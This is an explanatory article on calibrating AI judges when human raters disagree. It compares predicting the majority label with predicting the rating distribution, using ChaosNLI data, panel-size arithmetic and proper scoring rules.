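# What an AI judge should predict when human raters disagree

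## AI judges, human ratings and the meaning of calibration

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models in place of a human. Developers turned to judges because human ratings are expensive and slow to collect. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) cites earlier work showing that judges are now used for dialogue, summarisation, instruction following, reasoning and code generation. Developers use the judges' verdicts to rank finished models and to help train new ones. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns to produce the answers that a judge prefers.

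Many AI judges can give a probability with their verdict, for instance 0.8 that answer A is better than answer B. A judge counts as calibrated when these probabilities match what humans say. When people disagree about which answer is better, as they often do, it is unclear what the 0.8 should match. It could reflect the label most people choose, the share of people who choose it, or the judge's own chance of being wrong.

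### Checking a judge against human ratings

An *item* is one thing to rate, such as an answer or a pair of answers with its prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three formats for AI judges. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Reference-guided grading adds a worked solution to the prompt. In mathematics, this reduced the number of trials in which GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also includes a listwise format, in which the judge assesses several texts at once.

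To find out whether a judge can stand in for people, researchers have human *raters* label a sample of the items the judge labels. The *pool* is the whole population of raters the judge stands in for, and the *panel* is the handful who label a given item. The researchers then count how often the judge and the raters agree, usually with a correction for chance such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a judge is reliable if it agrees with humans on more than 80% of items and has a kappa above 0.6.

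These figures depend on which humans the judge has to agree with. Zheng and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4 with one randomly chosen human at a time. On the first turn of their test conversations, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix that a judge can agree with humans more often than humans agree with each other if it votes with the majority. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters.

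*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) likewise compares its judge with each rater separately, and finds a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the human raters' agreement with each other. More often, researchers first merge the panel's ratings into one *gold label*, which they treat as correct when they score the judge. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe this as mainstream practice and object that it discards what the disagreement could have revealed about the item or the raters.

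Papers use different rules to merge several raters' judgments into one. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) takes the majority vote of three raters on each of 100 records of an AI agent's work. *AMA-Bench* (2026) starts with at least two raters and brings in a third to adjudicate when needed. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), an error counts as present only if both raters flag it independently. A one-to-one split would therefore go to a third rater under the *AMA-Bench* rule but count as "no error" under the *Tiny Moves* rule.

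Merging human ratings also tends to make the judge look better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with individual human coders and with the majority vote of three coders. Using the vote raised agreement by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale. This is to be expected, since a vote cancels some of the individual mistakes and quirks that no judge could match.

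Gold labels hide more information the more often raters disagree. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) presents UPHELD, a set of conversations with five raters per turn. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the data points, and the AI judge matched the most common label more often when the raters agreed more.

### Calibration and the event it refers to

Calibration tests the judge's probabilities, which an agreement rate ignores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition, under which 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

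Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities of an event and its observed frequency, so it depends on which event counts as "correct". Even ordinary classification leaves a choice. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes a demanding condition, under which the probabilities for all the labels must match their frequencies, from a weaker and more practical one, which covers only the label the model ranks first.

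When several people rate each item, a judge's probability can refer to either of two events. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8. This could be the probability that the gold label is A, or that a rater drawn at random from the pool picks A. The gold label for a single item either is or isn't A, so one can check the 0.8 only over many items. The random rater's choice has a frequency even on a single item, which is the share of the pool that prefers A.

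The shares for all the labels together form the item's *rating distribution*. Nobody observes this distribution directly, but Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, estimate it from the label shares in a panel. These observed shares are called a *soft label*. If 80 of every 100 people in the pool prefer A, the judge's 0.8 is exactly right as the probability that a random rater prefers A, but too low as the probability that A is the majority label, which is certain.

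The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the judge's verdicts into *M* bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of verdicts in bin *m*, *n* is the number of verdicts in all, acc is the share of the bin's verdicts that match the gold label, and conf is their average confidence. An invented judge with 200 verdicts in three bins might look like this:

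| Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 90 (0.90) | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 42 (0.70) | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 26 (0.65) | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.065, so confidence differs from accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average. The ECE does not show that the judge is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third. A low ECE also does not make a judge useful. This judge got 158 of its 200 verdicts right, so if it had stated 0.79 every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its probabilities would not have helped to find the 42 mistakes.

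The score also depends on how one gets a probability from the judge. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the common methods on a small open model, Gemma-2-9B. Asking the model for a probability gave an ECE of 0.118. Sampling ten verdicts and taking the share that favoured each answer gave 0.140, and using the model's internal scores for "A" and "B" gave 0.129. When the model reasoned in writing before giving a probability, the ECE fell to 0.087. The "raters" were a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, under a range of personas, so these results are better evidence of how much the methods differ than of how closely any of them matches human raters.

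### Two judges that both output 0.5

Two AI judges can each give a probability of 0.5 that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B, but on very different evidence. The first judge has processed hundreds of ratings of very similar pairs, and those ratings split evenly, so it has good grounds for predicting that half the pool of raters will prefer A. The second judge has no useful evidence, perhaps because the item comes from a specialist field that its training data barely covered. Given only the second judge's 0.5, the pool might be unanimous for A, unanimous for B, or split in any proportion.

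*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) applies the standard names for the difference. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the spread of labels in the pool, and it remains however many ratings one collects. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the judge's uncertainty about the rating distribution, and more ratings reduce it. Suppose 50 people now rate the pair. If 48 of them prefer A, the second judge should move from 0.5 to nearly 1. If they split 25 to 25, it should stay at 0.5, but now because it predicts that raters are about evenly divided. The first judge already predicted this, so the ratings give it very little new information.

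Aleatoric uncertainty depends on the pool of raters. A medical question that divides the general public may not divide doctors. In Lail's account, aleatoric uncertainty also includes the inconsistency of raters who would label the same item differently on a second attempt, because that noise cannot be separated from real differences between people when each rater gives only one label.

Both judges predict 0.5, so the prediction alone can't distinguish them. Both predictions also have the maximum entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. This entropy is a judge's *total uncertainty*, which Lail splits into the two kinds with a formula. The same ambiguity occurs with a real judge. Lail gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra written descriptions of three-sided dice, many of them loaded, and had it forecast the rolls. When a description contained no information, the model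 predicted equal chances for all three faces, which is also the right forecast for a die known to be fair.

### An example with 100 items

An invented example allows exact comparisons between the three targets. A judge evaluates 100 items, each with two possible labels. The whole pool of raters agrees on 50 items and splits 60/40 on the other 50. For each item, A denotes the label that most of the pool chooses. A can be a different label from one item to the next, and the judge has to work out which it is. The gold label is the majority label of the whole pool, not of a small panel, so it is always A.

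This amount of disagreement is not extreme. Two randomly chosen raters agree on every unanimous item and on 52% of the split ones (0.6² + 0.4²), or 76% overall. The experts in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded, and far less often when ties were included.

For a 60/40 item there are three candidate predictions:

- **The majority label.** The judge gives A a probability close to 1. The event is "the gold label is A".
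- **The rating distribution.** The judge gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. The event is "a random rater picks A".
- **The judge's own error.** The judge reports the chance that its answer is wrong. The 60/40 split does not fix this number. It should be small for a judge with good evidence of how the pool divides, and large for one that is guessing.

On the unanimous items the first two predictions coincide at 1, so any difference between them in measured calibration comes from the split half.

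### ChaosNLI

Real data for such comparisons are scarce because estimating a rating distribution takes many raters. If 60% of the pool prefers A, the share observed among random raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100. The majority in a panel of five will differ from the pool's majority about 32% of the time.

Several studies of disagreement rely on ChaosNLI, a dataset introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020). It has 100 new ratings for each of 4,645 items. The items are short English texts, not answers from AI systems, so the results apply to AI judges only by analogy. Two older collections, SNLI and MNLI, supplied 3,113 of the items. Each of these pairs a context with a statement, and raters say whether the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely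 incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one item, the context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty raters chose entailment and fifty chose neutral.

The other 1,532 items come from a collection named αNLI and have two labels, because the rater picks which of two hypotheses better explains how one situation turned into another. Most later work leaves these items out. Lail uses the 3,113 three-label items, *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses only the same two sources, and Baan and colleagues run their main test on the SNLI part.

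Careless ratings would look just like disagreement in data like these, so Nie and colleagues screened their raters. Candidates first had to get five easy items right, and about 40% failed this test for the three-label task. Those who passed went through a training round. After that, roughly one item in ten was a check with a near-unanimous answer, and anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% lost access. The instructions told raters to choose the best category even if they felt uncertain, so a single rating does not show whether the rater also found a second label reasonable.

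For the three-label part of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which only three of the five original raters had backed the majority label. These 3,113 items are about 15% of the SNLI development set and 16% of the MNLI one, so ChaosNLI overstates how often people disagree about ordinary items of this kind. The average entropy of the ratings is 0.80 in the SNLI part. It was 0.31 in a pilot on 100 SNLI items where all five original raters had agreed, so some disagreement remained even there.

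Baan and colleagues say the αNLI items were also selected for borderline agreement, but Nie and colleagues report that they used the entire αNLI development set. On these unselected items, raters tend to be either close to unanimous or heavily divided.

The new ratings also overturned 25% of the old gold labels in the SNLI part and 32% in the MNLI part. One SNLI item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters called that entailment, but 93 of the next hundred called it neutral.

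## The case for predicting the majority label

On this view, a judge that gives answer A a score of 0.8 is predicting that, if panels rated many such items, the majority would agree with the judge on 80% of them. Most existing work already uses this kind of target. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) report that researchers mostly check judges against mean ratings or majority labels, although their own method predicts the whole distribution of ratings.

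The practical argument is that an evaluation has to end in one verdict. A developer releases one of two models, and a leaderboard puts one above the other. If a developer can show users only one of two answers and wants to please as many of them as possible, she should show the one most people prefer, whether 60% or 95% prefer it. The exact split would matter if one kind of mistake were worse than the other.

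Some statistical tools also need a single label per item. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the share of answers that a judge marks as right, because a judge that makes mistakes will usually get this share wrong. Their estimate of the true share is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where *p̂* is the share that the judge marks as correct, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of incorrect ones and marks 66% of all answers as correct, the corrected figure is 60%. The calculation assumes that every answer is either correct or incorrect. An answer that 60% of people call correct fits neither group, so Lee and colleagues assume that raters don't disagree,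 or that a protocol fixed in advance settles the matter.

Voting also removes careless ratings, which a judge doesn't need to predict. In ChaosNLI, the raters' average accuracy on the check items levelled off at about 92%. More than 95% of an earlier panel had agreed on each of those items, so most of the remaining 8% must be slips. If slips are independent, the majority of three such raters is right 98.2% of the time, and the majority of five is right 99.5% of the time.

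Many items have a right answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies judges that check answers to factual questions, where a rater who has the facts wrong is mistaken rather than unusual in taste. Other tasks are nearly as clear-cut, and raters agree so often that the majority label leaves out very little. For *AgentAbstain* (2026), three people labelled whether an AI agent had declined to act in each of 200 responses. They were unanimous on 91.5% of them, and the AI judge differed from their majority on only four responses.

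### Which label the guarantees refer to

The majority label is used most formally in *selective judging*, where a judge gives a verdict only when its confidence passes a threshold. Researchers set the threshold on a calibration set of items with human labels, so that the accepted verdicts match the human label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Because this guarantees only agreement with the human label, its value depends on how meaningful that label is.

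Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, want the judge to agree with the majority of human annotators. Where an item has several ratings, they define the human label as the most frequent one. But two of their datasets, ChatArena and Auto-J, have only one human rating per item. The guarantee there covers agreement with a single rater, which is not the same as agreement with the majority unless all raters agree.

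Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, limit the error rate among accepted verdicts on pairs of answers. They count a verdict as an error if it differs from the pair's single "ground truth" human preference, and they exclude ties. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend the approach to up to 20 candidate answers and assume that every item has a unique human favourite. That is a strong assumption with so many candidates, since different people may favour different good answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* is the best justified of the four because its guarantee refers to factual correctness, which the researchers establish by comparing each answer with a reference answer rather than by a vote.

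The mathematics works for labels from any source, provided the calibration items and the later items come from the same process, including the labelling. A threshold therefore supports claims only about the kind of label used to set it, such as a single rating or a three-person majority. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) demonstrates this problem using a related technique, which outputs a set of labels meant to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. In a simulation with three overlapping classes, sets calibrated on majority-vote labels contained the true label much less often than the majority-vote label.

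Scores against a single rater are also hard to interpret. In *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024) count a judge as accurate when it picks the same option as the human rater. On FeedbackQA, a dataset of answers that people rate from excellent to bad, the model Llama-3-8B matched the human rating 47% of the time. That score is poor if each answer has one correct rating, but it is close to the 48% rate at which human raters matched each other.

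### The right confidence depends on the size of the panel

The target can be stated exactly. Suppose a share *p* of the pool would label an item A, and a panel consists of *n* raters drawn independently from the pool, with *n* odd to avoid ties. If the judge's verdict is A and there are two possible labels, the probability that the panel's majority matches it is

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

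For a 60/40 item from the earlier example, the probability that the majority label is A is 0.60 with one rater. With three raters, the majority is A if all three choose A (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so the probability is 0.648. It rises to 0.683 with five raters and about 0.98 with 101.

So even a judge with perfect information about the pool can't state the right confidence without the panel size. If it has learned from panels of three to state 0.648 for a 60/40 item, it will be 33 percentage points too low for panels of 101, although the item and people's opinions of it are the same. Panels of three are also unstable, since two separate panels would give that item the same label only 54% of the time.

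Panel size affects the guarantees as well. Suppose that in the 100-item example the judge always picks A, can tell the 50 split items from the 50 unanimous ones, and has to match the human label on at least 90% of the verdicts it gives. Leaving aside the safety margin for a small calibration set, the number of verdicts it can give is:

| Raters per item | Right confidence on a 60/40 item | Verdicts the judge can give, out of 100 |
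|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 66 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 69 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 72 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | 100 |

With one rater per item, the judge has to hold back 34 verdicts, even though all 34 agree with most of the rater pool, while with 101 raters per item it can give every verdict. A developer who compares two judging systems by how many items they cover should therefore check that the rater panels were the same size.

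Defenders of the majority label can answer that the target is the majority of the whole pool, which a panel measures imperfectly. This removes the dependence on panel size and gives the confidence a clear meaning. Suppose the judge assigns an 80% chance to the pool splitting 60/40 for A and a 20% chance to it splitting 60/40 for B. Its confidence in A should be 0.56 against one rater, 0.59 against three and 0.79 against 101. As the panel grows, the figure approaches 0.8, the probability the judge assigns to most of the pool favoring A. However, nobody observes the pool's majority, and a judge that correctly predicts a 60/40 split and states 0.6 as its confidence will look badly calibrated when scored against that majority. In practice researchers use small panels, so it matters how often a panel's majority differs from the pool's.

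### How often a small panel picks the wrong label

ChaosNLI directly measures how often the majority of a hundred new raters reverses the old gold label. This happened for 25% of the items in the SNLI part and 32% in the MNLI part. Nie and colleagues list an MNLI example in which the context says that someone saw Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols, and the statement says that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire them. Three of the five original raters chose "neutral", but 94 of the hundred new raters chose "entailment" and only five chose "neutral".

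The two rates apply only to items with an original vote of three to two, which are the most likely to flip. The reversals make up 3.78% of the full SNLI development set and 5.08% of the full MNLI development set. These figures are minimums because they count every item outside the selection as unchanged. In the unselected αNLI part, which originally had one label per item, the new majority differed from that label on 10.64% of items.

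Chance alone could produce reversals on this scale. Suppose that, before anyone votes, every possible split of the pool between two labels is equally likely. After a three-to-two vote, the probability that most of the pool favours the losing label is 22/64, or 34%. The observed rates of 25% and 32% are a little lower. Even the pistols item could be an accident. If 5% of the pool favours "neutral", a panel of five will produce a "neutral" majority about one time in 900, and each development set has roughly 10,000 items. Nie and colleagues also used new raters, whom they screened and trained, so some of the reversals may reflect the change of raters.

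This weakens the majority-label view only to a limited extent. A five-person vote seems to be a good guide to the pool's majority on most items in these collections, but it is unreliable on the close ones. On those, a judge can be marked wrong even when it correctly predicts the pool's majority. For example, a judge that predicted "entailment" for the pistols item would have been marked wrong under the old label. A leading model's remaining errors probably include many such items. On the most divided items in ChaosNLI, most of the models that Nie and colleagues tested matched even the new majority less than 60% of the time.

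### What better aggregation can repair

Larger panels give much more reproducible majority labels, even on items chosen for disagreement. Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 people rate 200 items from each part of the dataset. The second group's majority matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, but matched the old gold labels on only 77.5% and 66%.

Panels get expensive as the split gets closer. Finding the pool's majority 95% of the time takes about 65 raters on a 60/40 item and about 270 on a 55/45 item. No panel can settle an even split, such as the one on the parachute item. Nie and colleagues paid up to about five cents a rating, or up to about $5 per item for 100 ratings. Their texts were short and typically took 10 to 13 seconds each to rate. Long answers from an AI system, or answers that only a specialist can assess, would cost far more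 to rate.

More votes also don't help when most people are wrong. If a maths problem has two plausible answers and only 40% of the rater pool can identify the correct one, a single rater is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three raters 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 raters about 2% of the time. The argument that items have right answers which a minority misses therefore supports majority voting only when most raters get the answer right.

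That is a reason to bring in experts. Suppose that two raters label each item and, as under the *AMA-Bench* rule, a third adjudicates if they disagree. If the third is just another member of the pool, the result is the same as a three-person vote, so a 60/40 item gets label A with probability 0.648. A better adjudicator raises this figure. If the adjudicator picks A with probability *e*, the final label is A with probability

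$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,e$$

For a 60/40 item, this probability is 0.36 + 0.48*e*, which reaches only 0.84 even if the adjudicator always picks A. In the other 16% of cases, the first two raters both choose B, so the item never reaches the adjudicator. The same limit applies to factual questions. If 70% of raters know the answer, a perfect adjudicator raises accuracy from 78% under a three-person vote to 91%. The other 9% are items on which the first two raters made the same mistake. Catching those would require the adjudicator to label every item, which would make the panel largely unnecessary.

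When raters disagree over a matter of preference, an expert who settles the label doesn't show that the losing side was mistaken. If a doctor breaks a tie over which of two explanations is clearer for patients, the label records a doctor's preference. The protocol still produces one label, as Lee and colleagues require, but the judge's probability is now partly a prediction of what doctors prefer.

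A third remedy keeps the vote but gives more weight to reliable raters. If raters make independent mistakes and the two labels are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *r* is log(*r*/(1 − *r*)). In a panel with one rater who is right 95% of the time and two who are right 70% of the time, the weights are 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85, so the strong rater outvotes the other two together. The panel's accuracy rises from 89% under a simple majority to 95%. For factual items rated by people of varying reliability, this weighting improves accuracy without requiring more ratings.

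It is hard to find out which raters are reliable. A common approach is to measure how often each rater agrees with the consensus, which works if every item has a right answer and most raters tend to find it. If the same 40% of people form the minority on every split item in the 100-item example, they agree with the majority only on the 50 unanimous items, so their estimated reliability is 0.5 and their weight is log 1, or zero. The labels become steadier, because 94% of three-person panels include at least one member of the majority, whose vote then decides the item. But they become steadier by ignoring 40% of the pool, who may have been careless or may just want something different from an answer.

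Check items with known answers, like those in ChaosNLI, avoid this problem. Careless raters fail them, while careful raters with minority tastes pass and keep a full vote. But when every rater has passed, the weights are about equal, so on a 60/40 item a panel of three again chooses A with probability 0.648.

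## The case for predicting the distribution of ratings

Better panels make the majority label more reproducible, but they don't change a 60/40 split in the rater pool. Some researchers think the judge should report that split.

Baan and colleagues require any measure of calibration to count a classifier as perfectly calibrated if it reports the exact rating distribution of every item. The usual ECE does not meet this requirement. In the 100-item example, a judge that reports every split exactly always ranks A first, so it matches the pool's majority on every item. But its confidence on the split items is only 0.6, so its ECE is 0.20. It could lower its ECE only by overstating the pool's agreement on those items. On ChaosNLI, a classifier that copied the panel's label shares got a worse ECE than an ordinary trained model.

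Baan and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for each item *x*:

$$f_c(x) = \Pr(Y = c \mid X = x) \quad \text{for every label } c$$

Here *f<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) is the probability that the judge gives to label *c*, and *Y* is the label that a randomly drawn rater would choose.

The item-by-item condition is much stricter than a condition on averages. Suppose another judge picks A on all 100 items with a confidence of 0.8. A random rater also picks A 80% of the time across the set, so this judge has an ECE of zero against random raters. Yet its confidence is 20 percentage points too low on every unanimous item and 20 points too high on every split one. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) still uses an ECE against random raters, because it measures the overconfidence a user would experience. The paper supplements it with scores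 that penalise errors on individual items.

### Why the split is worth knowing

Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that differences between raters carry information that a gold label leaves out. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the raters can't all be right. In one of her examples, someone who is asked whether everything is OK replies "I'm just mad at my agent". One careful rater could take that as a yes and another as a no.

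Plank does accept a single truth for questions on which people largely agree, such as the capital of Italy, and she treats slips of attention as errors. She criticizes researchers for making the same assumption about questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She finds that most papers that propose ways to learn from variation still test their methods against gold labels.

Li and colleagues apply the argument to AI judges. They want a judge to distinguish a contentious 50/50 split among people from a clear 80/20 preference, and both from a comparison with an objectively certain answer. The verdict "A" alone could describe any of the three. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) similarly argues that a model misrepresents reality if it expresses certainty about an ambiguous case.

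### Disagreement and judge error

With two labels, one can separate the judge's mistakes from the raters' disagreement exactly. Suppose a share *p*\* of the pool would answer yes to an item, and the judge reports *p*. Let *Y* be 1 if a randomly drawn rater says yes and 0 if she says no, and score the judge by the squared error (*p* − *Y*)². The error is (1 − *p*)² with probability *p*\* and *p*² with probability 1 − *p*\*, so its expected value is

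$$p^*(1-p)^2 + (1-p^*)p^2 = p^* - 2pp^* + p^2$$

Adding and subtracting *p*\*² gives

$$\underbrace{p^*(1-p^*)}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{(p-p^*)^2}_{\text{judge's error}}$$

The judge has no influence over the first term. The second is zero only if it reports *p*\*.

On a 60/40 item, a judge that reports 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, all of which comes from disagreement among the raters. A judge that reports 1 adds an error of 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 0.40. A second human from the same pool does worse than either judge. If her label is treated as a forecast of the next rater's choice, its expected squared error is 0.48, because the two raters differ 48% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that any rater or judge who gives only a verdict scores worse than the true distribution on items that divide people.

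For the 100-item example, the expected squared errors are:

| Probability the judge gives to A | Unanimous items | 60/40 items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact share (1 or 0.6) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Always 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this as a score that a forecaster optimizes in expectation by reporting the distribution she believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which gives the judge a penalty of −log of the probability it assigned to the rater's label. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily than squared error does. A judge that gives A a probability of 1 receives an infinite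 penalty if a rater picks B.

A proper scoring rule rewards a judge for reporting its honest probability of an event, but the developer chooses the event. That event can be a panel's majority verdict, so proper scoring alone doesn't refute the majority-label view. On an item that raters split 60/40, the best report is 0.648 for the majority of a three-person panel and 1 for the majority of the whole pool. The better argument for predicting individual ratings is that this preserves more information. Anyone who knows the split is 60/40 can calculate how a panel of any size would probably vote, but a report of 1 for the pool's majority fits a 60/40 item and a unanimous one equally well.

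The choice of score also matters once the individual rating is the target. Baan and colleagues measure the judge's distance from the rating distribution, which for two labels is |*p* − *p*\*|, and describe this measure as a proper scoring rule. It is proper if *p*\* is known, and their 100 ratings per item give a close estimate. With one rating per item, however, the measure becomes |*p* − *Y*|. Its expected value on a 60/40 item is 0.48 for a judge that reports 0.6, but only 0.40 for a judge that reports 1. Training a judge on this score with single ratings would therefore teach it to predict the majority label.

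### Learning the split from single ratings

Training a judge to predict splits does not require a large panel for every item. Imagine 10,000 items that look alike to the judge, all of them 60/40, with one rating each. About 6,000 of the ratings will be A and 4,000 will be B. The judge has to give all these items the same probability, and the total squared error,

$$6000(1-p)^2 + 4000p^2,$$

is smallest at *p* = 0.6. The judge learns 0.6 even though every label it saw was either A or B.

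The same happens when items differ. Training moves the judge's report in proportion to *p* − *Y*, whose average over possible raters is *p* − *p*\*. Individual ratings push the report too far in one direction or the other, but on average they push it towards the true share. Li and colleagues prove that a judge flexible enough to report any probability for any item maximises its expected score on single ratings by reporting the true shares.

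Single ratings do make training noisier. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compare training on one sampled label with training on the full soft label, using the logarithmic score. The average training signal is identical, but the sampled label adds variance of

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of raters choosing label *k*. This is zero for a unanimous item, 0.48 for a 60/40 item and 0.5 for an even split, so the judge needs more examples of the kinds of item that divide people. The extra noise need not be a serious handicap. When Tao and colleagues recalibrated finished classifiers, one rating per item worked as well as the full distribution.

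This works only if each label is one person's rating. If each label is the majority vote of three people, the judge learns 0.648 for the 10,000 items instead of 0.6. In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) show that, in a simple linear model with independent raters, training on individual ratings recovers the raters' probabilities. Training on majority votes instead exaggerates the log-odds by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the panel size, so larger panels make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

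Cheng and colleagues also find an advantage for majority votes. If the model's assumptions about how raters choose are wrong, collecting more individual ratings per item eventually stops improving its verdicts, while taking the majority vote of more raters keeps improving them. A developer who only needs to know which option most raters prefer may therefore do better with votes. The model in the study is far simpler than a language model, so it is unclear how large this advantage would be for an AI judge.

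Single ratings are also enough to compare two judges. The disagreement term is the same for both, so apart from sampling noise, the difference between their average squared errors comes from their own mistakes. A developer needs a second independent rating on each item to measure how far one judge is from the true distribution. Two raters differ with probability 2*p*\*(1 − *p*\*), so half their rate of disagreement estimates the disagreement term. In the 100-item example they differ on 24% of items, so a perfect judge would score 0.12. If a judge scores 0.15, the remaining 0.03 is its own error, equivalent to missing the true share by about 17 percentage points on every item.

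But identifying the items the judge got wrong takes a large panel on each item, not just two ratings. With three raters, the share choosing a label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so for an item that splits raters 60/40 the measured share is at least 6.7 percentage points off. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worry in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* that a judge trained on shares from small panels will learn the sampling noise, so they train theirs to tolerate small changes in the shares.

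### A decision that depends on a minority

Suppose a developer screens answers before users see them. She thinks showing an answer to someone who finds it harmful is four times as bad as withholding it from someone who doesn't. If a share *s* of people would call the answer harmful, the average loss per person is 4*s* if she shows it and 1 − *s* if she withholds it. The two are equal at *s* = 0.2, so she withholds an answer if at least 20% of raters would call it harmful.

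| Would call it harmful | Majority label | Cost of showing | Cost of withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | harmless | 0.20 | 0.95 | show |
| 25% | harmless | 1.00 | 0.75 | flag |
| 45% | harmless | 1.80 | 0.55 | flag |

All three answers have the same majority label, so the label doesn't help with this decision. If a judge learned from large panels, its confidence in that label hardly helps either. The probability that most of a 101-person panel would say "harmful" is below one in a million for both the 5% answer and the 25% answer. With three-person panels, the probabilities are 0.7% and 16%. A developer could then tell the two answers apart, but only because a small panel's majority sometimes differs from the pool's.

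She could ask five people to rate each answer and flag it if any of them objects. This would miss the answer that 25% of raters object to about 24% of the time, and flag the one that 5% object to about 23% of the time. A judge that accurately predicted the share of raters who object would avoid both mistakes.

Someone who prefers a single gold label could redefine it as "at least 20% of the pool would call this harmful". That target works for this developer, but another developer who considers harm nine times as bad as needless withholding would need a 10% threshold and a new set of labels. Both developers could use the same predicted distribution. Li and colleagues say one of their main reasons for preferring probabilistic judges is that they are useful for decisions where one kind of error is worse than another.

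### Objections to predicting the distribution

A rating distribution describes a particular pool of raters, and the choice of pool may be arbitrary. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that language researchers commonly don't control for who the raters are, how they were recruited or what motivates them. Li and colleagues simulated their raters using seven personas, and chose to give the "everyday user" four times the weight of each of the others, such as the safety advocate and the arts critic. The everyday user therefore makes up 40% of their pool, and a different weight would have changed the "correct" probabilities.

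The overall share of raters choosing an answer can also hide differences between groups. Suppose half the raters are doctors, who all choose A, and half are laypeople, of whom 20% choose A. The overall share is 60%, which describes neither group. The majority label has the same problem and can change more abruptly when the mix of raters changes. With four laypeople for every doctor, the share choosing A falls to 36% and the majority label changes from A to B. If a judge predicted each group's split, developers could calculate the result for any mix of the two. They would still have to decide whose ratings should count, which is not a statistical question.

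On factual items, a judge can accurately predict ratings that are wrong. For the earlier maths problem that only 40% of the pool can solve, a judge that reports the exact distribution gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. Such cases count against predicting the distribution, though predicting the majority vote does no better. When raters are competent, nearly all of them pick the same label, so the distribution and the majority vote are nearly the same.

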